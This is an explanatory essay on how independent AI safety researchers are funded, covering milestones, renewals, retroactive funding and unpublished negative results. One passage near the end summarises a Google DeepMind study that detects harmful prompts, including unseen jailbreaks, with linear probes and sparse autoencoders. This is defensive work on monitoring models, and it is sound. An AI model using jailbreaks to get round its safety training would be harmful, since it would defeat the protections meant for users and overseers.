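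The survey may be a poor guide to how longer grants affect independent researchers. It seems to suggest that longer grants don't make people in insecure positions bolder, and beginners are the most insecure of all. But an assistant professor faces a tenure review however long the grant is, while an independent researcher's next review is usually the renewal itself, which a longer stipend postpones. The survey didn't cover whether the researcher would then try something riskier or just worry about money six months later.

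The evidence on rejection applies more easily to unproven researchers, because the harm doesn't depend on seniority. If scientists with PhDs and university jobs stop applying after narrowly missing a grant, people with neither are at least as likely to. Richard Möhn gave up soon after two refusals. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing. The LTFF scored its applications on a fixed scale, so it could have done this in one line, though some applicants would have learned that they weren't close.

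A funder could also copy HHMI's wind-down money on a small scale. HHMI's two years of money equal 40% of a five-year appointment, and 40% of a six-month stipend is about ten weeks, or about $19,000 per person at $8,000 a month. This would cover the LTFF's mean reply time of 54 days with a couple of weeks to spare, so a researcher could finish the six months before applying for renewal. With a fixed budget, though, giving this money to five people would mean two fewer first grants, and Howell's results suggest that few other uses of the money would do more than first grants.

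## How do milestones and renewals work in AI safety?

AI safety researchers usually get a second payment in one of four ways. A funder pays an agreed grant in instalments, a training programme keeps some of its participants on, a researcher wins one separate grant after another, or a funder pays for work after it is done. These differ mainly in how much the researcher has to risk before the next payment.

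### Tranches that depend on progress

Foresight Institute usually pays a whole grant at once. Under its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), it may pay for larger, multi-year projects in tranches, and each later tranche depends on the grantee completing and reporting the previous milestones. The two sides agree on the milestones at the start, and the grantee reports on them twice a year.

"Successful completion" is a demanding condition for research. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* describes the same arrangement more loosely, with later payments depending on progress. The difference would matter to someone who promised a working tool and learned after five months why it couldn't work, because they would have made progress without completing the milestone.

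Few beginners will face this rule. The current call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000, still paid as a lump sum by default. Grantees send brief updates and must release their code, data and outputs as open source. For a small grant, the open-source requirement may be the better check, because other researchers can try the code.

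### A mentored programme with an extension

MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, or $19,200, and then offers some of them an extension of 6 or 12 months. Fellows complete two milestones in the first 12 weeks. In past programmes these were a research plan and a poster, which fellows presented at a symposium. MATS decides who gets an extension based on a double-blind review of the two milestones and the mentor's endorsement.

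In recent cohorts, MATS has accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension. In January 2026 it said that about 75% of all fellows continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply for an extension. In a cohort of 120, the size given in MATS's *Summer 2026*, about 113 would apply and 90 would stay.

This review is far more lenient than the one in the earlier worked example, where 32 of 100 grantees continued. But MATS has already turned away about 19 of every 20 applicants, so most of its fellows are probably strong, and the loss of good researchers from a harsh review would outweigh the savings in stipends. The review also takes little of the fellows' time, since it uses work they had to produce anyway.

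MATS now arranges the stipend, housing and computing for its extension, which typically begins about two weeks after the main programme ends. In 2023, many participants had to apply for extension funding from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was running short of money at the time.

The review has two weaknesses. The mentor's endorsement isn't blind, and a mentor may want to keep a useful fellow on their own project. Twelve weeks of close supervision also give only a little evidence of how a fellow will work alone, although MATS expects a high degree of autonomy in the extension, which makes up about 60% of fellows' time in the programme.

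### Separate grants that grow with results

The LTFF's grants to Alexander Turner show how a researcher can build up funding without any promise of renewal. Bergal and colleagues list five:

| Year | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | When and why AI designs seek power over their environment | $30,000 |
| 2021 | A formal account of how AI systems can avoid side effects | $30,000 |
| 2022 | Twelve-month supplement to a fellowship at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley | $31,500 |
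| 2023 | Steering vectors, for a team of five | $115,411 |
| 2023 | A year's stipend for research on how AI systems acquire their goals and what happens inside them | $220,000, approved but not yet paid when the managers wrote their report |

(The fund also recommended $30,000 for Turner in April 2019. It isn't clear whether this is the 2020 grant under an earlier date or a sixth grant.)

Turner's funding stayed almost flat for three years and then jumped. The last grant was larger than the other four combined, which totaled $206,911. Each grant was for a new project, not an installment of an earlier grant, and each time the managers made a new decision with more of Turner's finished work to look at.

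Oliver Habryka thought it more important to reward Turner for results that proved Habryka partly wrong than to reward work whose effects he could already predict. This is a good test for a renewal because it compares the results with what the evaluator expected. It works less well when the evaluator was enthusiastic from the start, and it requires the same evaluator to judge the renewal.

In other series, later grants lasted longer but did not pay more per month. In November 2022 the fund gave Maximilian Kaufmann, an early-career researcher, $20,000 for four months to try out research. The following March it gave Max Kaufmann, apparently the same person, $45,000 for nine months' work with the researcher Owain Evans and others. Both grants come to $5,000 a month, but the second gave him more than twice as long before he had to apply again.

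Regrantors can renew a grant faster because they need to convince fewer people. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a regrantor at Manifund, gave $200,000 for computing and other costs to a group of projects that the researcher Ethan Perez was mentoring. Two months later, after seeing their progress and learning that they were still short of money, he gave another $200,000. The two grants used up roughly his whole budget, so he could not have funded a third, whatever the results.

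The next grant can also come from a different funder. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 from the LTFF in February 2023 for six months of research. That same year, the Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave him $25,000, and an individual donor gave another $25,000. Bloom sent Abramovitch monthly updates, as often as the strictest funders ask for them, but nothing indicates that his funding depended on them.

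### Payment after the work is done

A funder can also wait until research is finished and pay for whatever turned out to be useful. Finished research is easier to judge than a proposal, but the researcher needs money to live on in the meantime. Manifund tried to solve this with impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project. Investors buy shares at the start, and the researcher lives on that money. If a funder later awards the project a prize, the shareholders divide it. Manifund explains that the researcher can keep some of the shares, like a founder with equity in a start-up.

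Retroactive funding helps only if investors are better than the funder at choosing people. In the earlier worked example, half a year's research costs $40,000, and a strong researcher's work is worth $150,000. If one project in five succeeds, investors need a prize of $200,000 per success to break even, which is more than the work is worth. If they can find people with an even chance of success, a prize of $80,000 is enough, and the funder gets $150,000 of research for it. The prize must also be less than the full value of the work, or the investors would keep all the benefit.

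The trials were small. In 2023 Manifund moved about $45,000 through impact certificates and about $2 million through ordinary grants. In the first trial, on forecasting, 20 projects shared $30,000. Manifund graded it 7 out of 10 because everything had worked, though it thought the projects were not quite as good as those in an earlier round of ordinary grants. A second trial let people entering an Open Philanthropy essay contest, with $225,000 in prizes, use certificates to sell a share of their possible winnings. It included only five essays, none of which won, and Manifund graded it 2 out of 10.

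Manifund had the most trouble finding funders willing to pay for work that was already done, according to its 2023 review. Investors also had to do the job of grant evaluators, and feedback was slow because projects took so long. Manifund responded with a round that paid out about $10,000 a month for three months.

The largest round came with *ACX Grants 2024*, run by the writer Scott Alexander. Manifund describes how he directed $1.35 million to 33 projects up front, after which the remaining applicants could try the impact market. This protected the best projects from an experimental system, but it left investors to choose among those Alexander had passed over, which is adverse selection again.

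In *What happened to impact markets*, one of Manifund's founders writes that the plan to prove the idea with small trials "didn't pan out". Too few people had the skills of an angel investor, and the benefits at that scale weren't worth the complication. After the first round opened, the team had nothing to do for six months while the grantees worked. When he proposed a session on impact markets at a conference this year, nobody signed up.

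He still thinks markets are the best way to coordinate charity on a large scale, and that language models may make unusual assets cheaper to price. But for now he suggests that more charitable founders set up companies, so that donors can buy shares in them or pay for what they produce. This doesn't help someone who wants six months to test a theory and has nothing to sell.

The trials also did not show whether investors would cover a beginner's living costs. The average prize in the forecasting round was $1,500, less than a week's funding at the $8,000 a month that the LTFF paid people continuing MATS projects.

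### What can count as a milestone?

A replication suits a newcomer because the reviewer already knows roughly what the answer should be. In March 2023 the LTFF gave $5,300 for three months to a mathematician moving into AI safety, whose goals included replicating an interpretability paper. But if a replication fails, either the newcomer's code or the original paper may be wrong, and finding out which can take longer than the replication did. Replication is also weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2023, since AI agents can now do most of the engineering.

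The next step up is a working experiment, where the researcher has the code running by an agreed date, has measured how well existing methods do, and can show a first result. This is a good test of whether they can get things done, though it doesn't show whether the question was worth asking.

Written work makes a fair milestone when the researcher controls whether it gets finished. The LTFF paid $8,000 for six weeks of work on a series of blog posts explaining singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. It also paid $1,200 for 40 hours to finish a paper on governing AI through access to computing power. A manager could check within minutes whether either text existed. Conference acceptance is a much worse milestone because it depends on reviewers, who often disagree with each other and may take months to decide.

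A written decision to stop is probably the least common milestone. It would state what the researcher tried, what happened and why the idea isn't worth more time. A funder can read it in a few minutes and see judgment that a finished paper may hide. But researchers are unlikely to write one if doing so ends their stipend. If someone on $8,000 a month gives up on a six-month project after three months, the funder should let them spend the remaining $24,000 on a better question.

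A project is easiest to stop early, before anyone has much invested in it. In one large MATS stream, researchers from Anthropic and other organisations pitch projects to the fellows, who have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. A funder could copy this by making the first milestone a choice between two or three projects, with a page explaining why the researcher rejected the others.

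### Rewriting a poor milestone

Suppose a researcher has a new method for detecting when a language model is lying, and the grant agreement requires them to publish a paper showing that the method works. If it doesn't work, an honest researcher misses the milestone, while a less honest one keeps changing the test until something looks good. Even if the method works, a slow journal could cost the researcher the next payment.

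A better version would be:

> By the end of month four, compare the new method with the best existing one, testing each on at least 400 new examples. Before starting, send us the measure of success and the smallest improvement that would matter. Afterwards, send us the code, all the results and one page on whether to continue, change course or stop. You meet this milestone by running the comparison as described, whichever method wins.

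A failed experiment is informative only if it used enough examples. Suppose the existing method catches 60% of lies and the new one really catches 70%. With 50 examples for each method, a standard statistical test would detect the improvement only about 18% of the time. Finding no difference would be inconclusive, because a good method would probably have failed too. With 400 examples each, the test would detect the improvement about 84% of the time, so finding no difference would be a negative result, meaning evidence against the idea from a test that could have supported it.

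Without the minimum, the new wording would reward small, unconvincing tests like those the AI agents ran for Kirgis and colleagues. Even with it, a researcher could choose a question that nobody cares about, so the funder has to read the plan before the work begins. Reading the plan probably takes half an hour and is more useful than spending the same time on the final report.

The method is harder to apply to theory, where there may be nothing to count. A theorist could promise to apply the theory to a specific case where it might fail and, if it does, to write down where the argument fails. The funder would still need someone who can follow the argument.

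### How fixed targets distort the work

Researchers agree to milestones when they know least about the project. If they find something better in month two, fixed targets give them a reason to ignore it. Mario Capecchi spent his NIH grant on the project the reviewers had told him to drop, so he would have missed any milestones for the two projects they liked.

Foresight encourages speculative, high-risk proposals but may tie later tranches to the successful completion of milestones. To protect those later payments, a sensible applicant for a large, multi-year grant would describe a bold aim but set milestones they were nearly certain to reach. Foresight would then learn very little from the milestones about whether the bold part was working.

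A target can also affect how people present their results. Habryka valued Turner's work on power-seeking AI but regretted its overly academic and formal presentation, which led readers to overinterpret the results. Turner seemed to regret this too. Habryka had often seen the same problem in academic work done partly to make the field look legitimate. If the next payment required a published paper, researchers would be more tempted to make a modest result look impressive.

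Fixed dates also distort funders' behaviour. Manifund's larger regrantors had budgets for 2023, and until the last couple of weeks of the year it looked as if much of the money would go unspent. Then several of them recommended grants at once, totalling more than Manifund had left, and it had to reject two that it would have approved at another time. Manifund thought it unlikely that the best opportunities had all turned up in December, and concluded that it should set up future budgets differently.

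### Who has time to check?

Milestones are useful only if somebody reads what the researcher sends. In the September 2023 discussion that Linch Zhang hosted, one participant put the LTFF's staff at about 1.5 full-time equivalents for some 250 grants a year. At 1,800 working hours per full-time job, this is about 11 hours per grant, including the time spent reading applications the fund rejected. Two two-hour milestone reviews per grant would have taken 1,000 hours a year, more than a third of the total.

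The same participant estimated that Open Philanthropy's community-building team made 350 to 450 grants with seven or eight full-time staff, or roughly 50 grants per person, compared with about 170 per person at the LTFF. Even so, he had heard from grantees that Open Philanthropy was also slow to reply.

MATS solves the problem by having mentors and research managers do the checking. A mentor has spent at least 12 hours hearing about the project before the extension decision. Research managers employed by MATS also meet most fellows weekly and help when they get stuck. A small fund could get some of this cheaply by paying an experienced researcher to spend an hour a month with each grantee. That would add only six hours per grantee over six months, but at the LTFF's scale it would take 1,500 hours a year, close to a full-time job.

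### Light reporting or strict conditions?

Funders that set strict conditions usually make larger grants or have to account for public money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers £50,000 to £200,000 through its Challenge Fund and expects grantees to report against financial and non-financial performance metrics and attend regular progress meetings. As in the Alignment Project, it pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports. AISI adopted these terms after feedback that waiting until the end of a project to be paid was hard on smaller organisations.

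Outside AI safety, the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* tie payments to milestones that the foundation must approve. A satisfactory progress report must show meaningful progress against the targets, and the foundation can change the dates or amounts of payments at its reasonable discretion. Grantees also need written approval to change a budget category by more than 10%. For a programme employing dozens of people, these terms let the funder stop before a failing plan uses up the rest of the money. Clear conditions can also protect grantees, because a funder who has agreed on a target can't easily invent a new reason to refuse payment.

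If a monthly report takes one working day, it uses about 5% of a researcher's time, or about $2,300 of a six-month stipend of $48,000. Foresight's twice-yearly report would take less than 1%. The extra reports may be worth the time if somebody sends back useful criticism, but not if nobody responds.

EA Funds takes the lighter approach with its new Transformative AI Fund, which it describes as tolerant of failure. Its staff expect most grants to return little or nothing, and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. They plan to publish quarterly reports on the whole fund, including impact assessments. If most grants will fail, it makes little sense to punish each grantee for missing a target, but the fund still has to learn which kinds of grants succeed.

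Jaeson Booker, the software engineer who founded the proposed AI Safety Research Fund, rejected the usual impact assessments because he thought their mathematics was often meaningless and mostly justified what people already felt. He planned to treat grants as an investment portfolio, keep in touch with the researchers and help them find collaborators and more money. He would judge the whole portfolio by how much research it produced, how many other researchers built on that work and what new insights came from it. This is still an impact assessment, but it covers all the grants together and doesn't require guessing each one's value beforehand.

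The fund seems never to have made a grant. Its plan lists a fiscal sponsor, a website and the ability to accept donations as completed by September 2025, but not the first grants, which were due that October. The AI Safety Research Fund was also trying to raise $25,000 on Manifund to get started. Neel Nanda asked there what evidence Booker had of better judgment than his donors, and Ryan Kidd of MATS asked why a new fund wouldn't run into the same shortages of money and good grantmakers as the old ones. Booker replied that he was betting on finding new donors, not on making better decisions. In April 2026 the fundraising page still reported no grants, though some may have followed since. (The similarly named fund in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* is separate and has completed two rounds.)

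Light reporting looks better than strict conditions for a six-month stipend. A one-page report and a conversation halfway through would catch most problems, and a researcher who wants a renewal has enough reason to take both seriously. Strict conditions make more sense for a grant of several hundred thousand dollars over several years, because stopping early saves much more than the checking costs.

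### When the funder runs short of money

A researcher can meet every milestone and still lose their funding if the funder raises its bar. In July 2023, the LTFF was applying a higher bar to applications and putting on hold roughly the bottom 40% of those that cleared it. If it had treated its earlier 2022 grants the same way, it would have rejected 28 of every 100 and funded only about 43 without a wait. This estimate assumes that the managers scored consistently and that the hold would have affected the same proportion of those grants.

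A hold can be harder on a researcher than a refusal, because the researcher has to guess whether the money will come before deciding whether to take a job. Asya Bergal expected to make several of the held grants after a fundraising round, and the fund tried to refer others to different grantmakers. Zhang said that both the waiting and the referrals made applicants wait longer for an answer.

How many researchers got an answer depended partly on small donors to the LTFF. Open Philanthropy had offered to add two dollars for every dollar these donors gave, up to $3.5 million. They had to give $1.75 million for the fund to receive the full match, and the combined $5.25 million would have covered about five months at its recent rate of spending. Bergal warned that the bar for funding would vary more from then on and depend more on individual donations.

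A change of priorities can have the same effect as a shortage. Foresight's Secure AI programme funded tools for forecasting and automated research, among other things. Foresight later announced a change of focus and said it would support only a few exceptional projects in that year's third-quarter round. The current call covers locally owned computing, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science instead. Someone who had done good work on a forecasting tool might find no category that fitted the next stage.

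The LTFF's closure leaves its recent grantees in a similar position. They can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which the LTFF's former lead, Caleb Parikh, will advise. But new staff with a stronger interest in new organisations will make the decisions, so a grantee who spent years earning one manager's confidence will have to convince someone else.

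## Why does so much funded work go unpublished?

Grantees need finished work to persuade a new funder, but many have little that anyone else can read. People often confuse three possible reasons for this. The funder may have left the grant off its public record even though the research is online, the project may have produced nothing, or the researcher may have found something and never written it up.

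### Grants kept off the public record

Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the LTFF not to publish a report on their grants. According to Bergal and colleagues, these grants were worth $1.41 million in total, or roughly $27,000 each, and made up about 11% of the $13.0 million the managers recommended. The fund lists dozens of other grants under "Anonymous", with only the purpose and amount.

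EA Funds made public reports optional in November 2021. The announcement, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021), told individuals that opting out would very rarely affect their chances of getting a grant, and told established organisations that it might slightly reduce theirs. Several people had said they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. An applicant might worry about future employers, or want money for mental health support privately.

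Some donors objected to making public reports optional, especially after the collapse of FTX. In the comments on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, one called the fund a black box that could be paying its managers' friends. Another suggested publishing totals for each type of private grant without naming anyone. The fund's representative liked the idea but thought some grantees might not want to appear even in a broad category. Asya Bergal, who had pushed for the change, still defended it in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. She cared more about making good grants than about what outsiders could learn from the fund's reports, though she thought people could disagree about this.

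The donors had a fair complaint about accountability, but these figures don't measure how much research went unpublished, because whether a grantee is named doesn't determine whether they publish.

### Grants with nothing to show

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched Google and two forums for information on 23 LTFF grants that were at least two years old. He found very little about six of them. Those six averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, though with so few grants the difference may be chance.

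When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. He had at first been inclined to treat a grant with no visible output as a failure, but he couldn't tell an unproductive project from an unpublished one without asking the grantee.

Many grants also paid for something other than research. The LTFF spent $7,500 on one person's university course in the mathematics of machine learning. That grant succeeded if the student then got a job in AI safety, even if no paper came of it.

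Funders can also miss existing reports. When Caleb Parikh wrote about a $72,827 grant for a workshop in Japan, he had not yet reviewed how it went. He later added that Conjecture, the AI company that organised the workshop, had pointed him to its retrospective.

### Why researchers don't write up what they find

Writing comes last, so it suffers when a project runs late. The LTFF sometimes made separate grants for finishing work. It gave one person $11,560 for two months to complete a report on AI governance and write a related article, and gave another person $26,000 for the software engineering needed to revise and resubmit a paper. These grants helped people who still wanted to finish and thought to ask. A researcher who has started a full-time job has to write in the evenings about a project that may no longer matter to their career.

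Other projects end with a result that seems too weak to write about. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* describes some of the projects one researcher did during a sabbatical spent learning AI safety. A few others had already led to useful posts. The write-up covers those that "still have something to say", even if their results were mostly negative, and leaves out the rest. A reader replied that having code and a write-up for each put these well ahead of most failed projects, and asked to hear about the ones that had ended earlier.

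The next instalment, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*, replaced "failed" with "minor" in its title after readers complained that negative or inconclusive results still show something. It also gave a different reason for leaving work unpublished. The researcher was by then working on a project with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, and wasn't ready to write about it because Redwood has a high bar for publication. A high bar keeps out some poor work, but it also delays or hides results that fall just short of it.

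Negative results can take as much work to write up as positive ones and bring less credit. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that the effort may not be worthwhile if other researchers don't respect the venue. An established team can more easily put in that effort. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members already had salaries and reputations, published negative results on sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret) and announced that it was giving the tool lower priority.

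A newcomer about to apply for renewal has more to lose from publishing weak results. Richard Möhn was open about his in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, but somebody in his position might well be tempted to hide theirs. Sempere kept his judgements of individual grants private partly because a bad public review might make people treat a grantee poorly. A researcher can have the same worry about publishing their own disappointing result.

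Funders often don't require a public write-up. Some LTFF grants included one, such as a $35,625 grant for three months of study, after which the grantee was meant to publish what they had learned. Many of the fund's one-line descriptions mention only research or upskilling. A private report may help the funder decide whether to renew a grant, but other researchers never see it.

The fund's own managers also didn't write reports unless someone pressed them, so it is unsurprising that researchers with no income don't either. When Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports on grants, she hoped individual managers would keep writing them. She later said it should have been obvious that they wouldn't without her active encouragement.

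Finally, some researchers keep results private because they might help people build dangerous AI. One alignment researcher has argued that almost any insight about AI carries this risk, since far more people and money go into making AI more capable than into making it safe. On this view, researchers should share ideas only with trusted colleagues. This is a good reason to withhold a method that makes models much more powerful, but a much less convincing reason to withhold a beginner's failed replication. Outsiders also can't check whether a researcher is being careful or is embarrassed by the result.

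### How often do null results go unwritten?

The best measurement comes from *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014), which followed 221 experiments that a programme called TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. Researchers proposed experiments, such as changing the wording of a survey question, and TESS ran the best ones on representative samples of Americans. It reviewed every proposal and required samples large enough to detect an effect, so most of the null results were probably not just due to poor design or small samples.

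Franco and colleagues searched online for each experiment, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments they couldn't trace. They classified a result as strong if all or most of the researchers' hypotheses held up, null if all or most did not, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
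| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Researchers never wrote up most of the missing null results. Of the 17 they did write up, 10 (59%) were published, compared with 64% of the strong results they wrote up, a difference that was not statistically significant. Journals could still be partly responsible, since researchers may have written up only their most publishable null results, or given up because they expected a rejection.

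Twenty-six researchers who hadn't written up a null result explained why in some detail. Fifteen believed their result had no chance of publication, even though some found it interesting. Nine had given theirs lower priority and turned to other projects. The other two eventually used smaller and less representative samples to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses.

Little seems to have improved since. *Let's get negative about scholarly publishing* (2025) concludes that efforts to fix the problem have been fragmentary and "have failed to make a dent". It cites a July 2025 report that almost all scientists see the value of sharing null results but struggle to publish them. Springer Nature's *The State of Null Results*, a white paper from the same month, drew on a survey of more than 11,000 researchers.

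The problem could be better or worse in AI safety than in social science. AI safety researchers can publish a blog post without an editor's approval, so the most common excuse in the TESS emails is weaker. But the TESS researchers mostly had university posts, and they already had their data. An independent researcher may have no money left and a half-working experiment that doesn't settle anything.

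### Why AI safety has no such count

To repeat this study, somebody would need to list every experiment that began and find out how each one ended. TESS kept an archive of its experiments, but AI safety funders mostly list people and stipends. A six-month stipend may cover several projects, or a different project from the one in the application. Anonymous and unlisted grants make it even harder to ask the researchers what happened.

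Surveys of published work can't fill the gap in information about unpublished work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* draws on public papers and blog posts but generally leaves out documents that researchers share privately. Its reviewers say they try to include early-stage work but generally fail.

The closest available count comes from *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which reports that 75% of one group of MATS fellows published results in some form, counting papers, forum posts and code. The group had 36 members, so if all of them answered, about nine had published nothing when MATS asked. Some of them may have published later, and others may have had nothing to publish, so the figure doesn't measure how many results were never published. People working without the kind of supervision MATS provides probably publish less.

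### What does it cost when nobody reports a dead end?

Suppose ten grantees, each on $8,000 a month, spend two months on the same idea before discovering that it doesn't work. This costs their funders $160,000, or about as much as four average LTFF grants. (These numbers are invented.) One grantee could have produced this useful result for $16,000, so the other $144,000 was spent on repeating it nine times.

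Taking a week to write up the failure costs the first grantee about $1,850 of their stipend. That is worthwhile if the write-up has at least a 12% chance of saving one other person the two months. But the grantee would be giving up the week for someone else's benefit, and a grantee with three weeks of money left will probably spend it on a job application instead.

Researchers sometimes work on the same question. Between May 2022 and January 2023, the LTFF made three grants, totaling about $224,000, to two groups studying modularity, the degree to which a neural network divides into parts with separate functions. A failed approach found by one group could easily have mattered to the other, though nothing suggests that either repeated the other's mistakes.

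The real saving from a write-up would usually be less than $144,000. Grantees who start in the same month can't read about each other's failures in time, and a second attempt sometimes catches a mistake in the first. Readers also need to trust that the researchers were competent. Otherwise, as *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* points out, a failed project is almost no evidence against an idea.

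When an unproven researcher can't get an idea to work, that is only weak evidence that the idea is bad. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, bad ideas never work, and a skilled researcher can get a good idea to work 80% of the time, while a beginner manages it 20% of the time. The chance that the idea is good falls to 17% if the skilled researcher fails, but only to 44% if the beginner does. After a beginner's failure, the next person may reasonably try the idea anyway. A beginner's report of a dead end is much more useful if readers can check how the beginner tested the idea.

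### A literature that shows mostly successes

Unreported failures also make experiments seem to succeed much more often than they do, which is called the file-drawer problem. In the TESS archive there were about two strong results for every null one, but among the published studies there were nearly six.

Franco and colleagues consider this worse than the wasted effort. If the idea doesn't work but each of the ten grantees has a 5% chance of getting a positive result by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. If one does and only that grantee publishes, the literature contains one success and no failures. Another researcher may then spend six months building on that result and, when the work fails, will probably suspect their own code first.

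If nearly every project that funders see in print succeeded, an honest negative result will look like poor performance when its author asks for a renewal. This gives later grantees another reason not to publish their negative results.

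## Should half-finished work be published, and in what form?

Polishing research before sharing it takes time that an author could spend on more research. In November 2022, the AI company Conjecture concluded that it had polished its work too much. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) write in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, that they did so because they overestimated how much it would help them raise money and because they didn't want to embarrass themselves. They called so much polishing a bad policy and promised to publish imperfect, "sometimes even stupid" work more often.

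They also urged other organisations to share short experiments, because conversations with interpretability researchers had convinced them that a lot of useful knowledge was unpublished. Neel Nanda agreed strongly in the comments. He thought there were many questions where a day's work would produce something worth a rough blog post. He had tried to lower his bar for writing these posts but still mostly put them off.

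Conjecture's interpretability team reported in a retrospective that it had learned more in its last two months than in its first six. But the company credited this to shorter research cycles, and had only just committed to publishing faster. The retrospective is therefore decent evidence that polishing wastes time, but weaker evidence that rough posts help readers.

### What does early publication gain?

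Publishing half-finished work most obviously helps other people avoid dead ends. It also brings the researcher criticism while there is still time to change the project. If a reader points out in month two that the experiment lacks a proper comparison, the researcher can add one, whereas the same comment on a finished paper usually leads only to a sentence about limitations.

Early publication also suits the timing of renewals. Someone on a six-month stipend has to reapply after about four months to allow for the LTFF's mean reply time. Unlike a paper in month eight, a post in month three gives readers a month to comment before the application and gives the funder something that outsiders have already looked at.

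Rough work can also improve people's opinion of its authors. Ben Pace, who read Conjecture's retrospective, had earlier told the company to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. He had worried that the work would be much worse than it was, and put the team's competence at about the 88th percentile of what he had expected.

Finally, results about AI models go out of date quickly. A reader of one researcher's notes on how language models multiply already doubted that many other people would look at the work, which was then four months old.

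### Three projects that a newcomer abandoned

Those notes belonged to a researcher who writes as Boris the Brave. In June 2025 he published *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, which covers three projects and links to a short write-up and code for each.

The multiplication project started from an earlier finding that language models represent numbers on a kind of spiral, which they use for addition. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so Boris wondered whether models multiply by adding logarithms in the same way. He found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked the logarithm of a number, but deleting it had no significant effect that he could find, and he saw no sign of a spiral. He decided that models probably multiply in some other way, partly because logarithms are hard for this type of network to compute. Anyone with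 the same idea can start from his adapted code, or read his reasons and try something else.

Boris also trained a small network to memorise random true-or-false facts, hoping to learn why it is so difficult to see how language models store knowledge. The network memorised about two bits for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which he later discovered was a standard result. His explanation of the difficulty is more useful to a reader. He thinks the network uses coincidences among the facts to pack them together, so its parts may have no meaning for a researcher to find. He saw hints of more in the mathematics but didn't reach anything conclusive.

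Boris tried this problem even though Nanda had told him it was "cursed" and Google DeepMind had already put considerable effort into it. Reports of dead ends won't stop everyone, but in this case that may not matter, since he started all three projects to learn.

In the remaining project he tried out ITDA, a new relative of the sparse autoencoder that needs much less compute, using an advance copy of the paper. He extended the code and improved one measure of its accuracy by 10%, then stopped because he doubted the quality of what it found and had several other things to do. The improved code was probably the easiest part of the post for someone else to reuse, but it was in a private repository, which a reader who discussed the projects with him at some length noticed only later.

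That reader also mentioned a recent paper on ITDA that he had helped with, and offered to introduce Boris to people who might support his research. Boris had struggled to find collaborators and hadn't expected anyone to read the projects so closely. He had already joined MATS, so he needed the help less than most newcomers would.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild this list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept a person can recognise.

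In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this was useful for a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting prompts with a harmful purpose. Some of these prompts used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

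A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's state, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when applied to the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the state, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the task needed.

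Readers can reuse a good deal of this:

- Linear probes are cheap and may already be good enough for monitoring models.
- Somebody who needs an autoencoder for chat models can adapt an existing one, since training from scratch worked no better.
- Autoencoders can help find faults in a dataset. The team used them to discover that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a detector could have learned instead of harmfulness.

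The team corrected the formatting before comparing the methods. This made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probes also benefited from the cleaner data.

Smith and colleagues tested one task and wrote that no single negative result should change people's minds very much. They gave autoencoders lower priority because other researchers had found similar problems. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match autoencoders at several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

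A Google DeepMind team didn't think its material would make a good paper, so it published a list of loosely connected findings instead. The team's first progress update had used the same format, combining early steps in larger projects with small investigations, replications and negative results that didn't meet its bar for a paper.

### Does rough work do harm?

Rough posts take up readers' time. Suppose 300 people each spend five minutes on a report of a failed idea. This takes 25 hours in total, so the post needs about a 31% chance of saving someone two weeks of work (80 hours). If a clear opening lets 270 of them see within half a minute that the post isn't for them, the total is under five hours, and a 6% chance is enough. (These numbers are invented.)

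A reader of *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*, Boris's follow-up, liked the projects but found it hard to call them safety research, and thought their main value was as practice in machine learning. Most researchers therefore have good reason to skip them, but a funder who has paid for someone to learn the field's skills will want to see this kind of practice.

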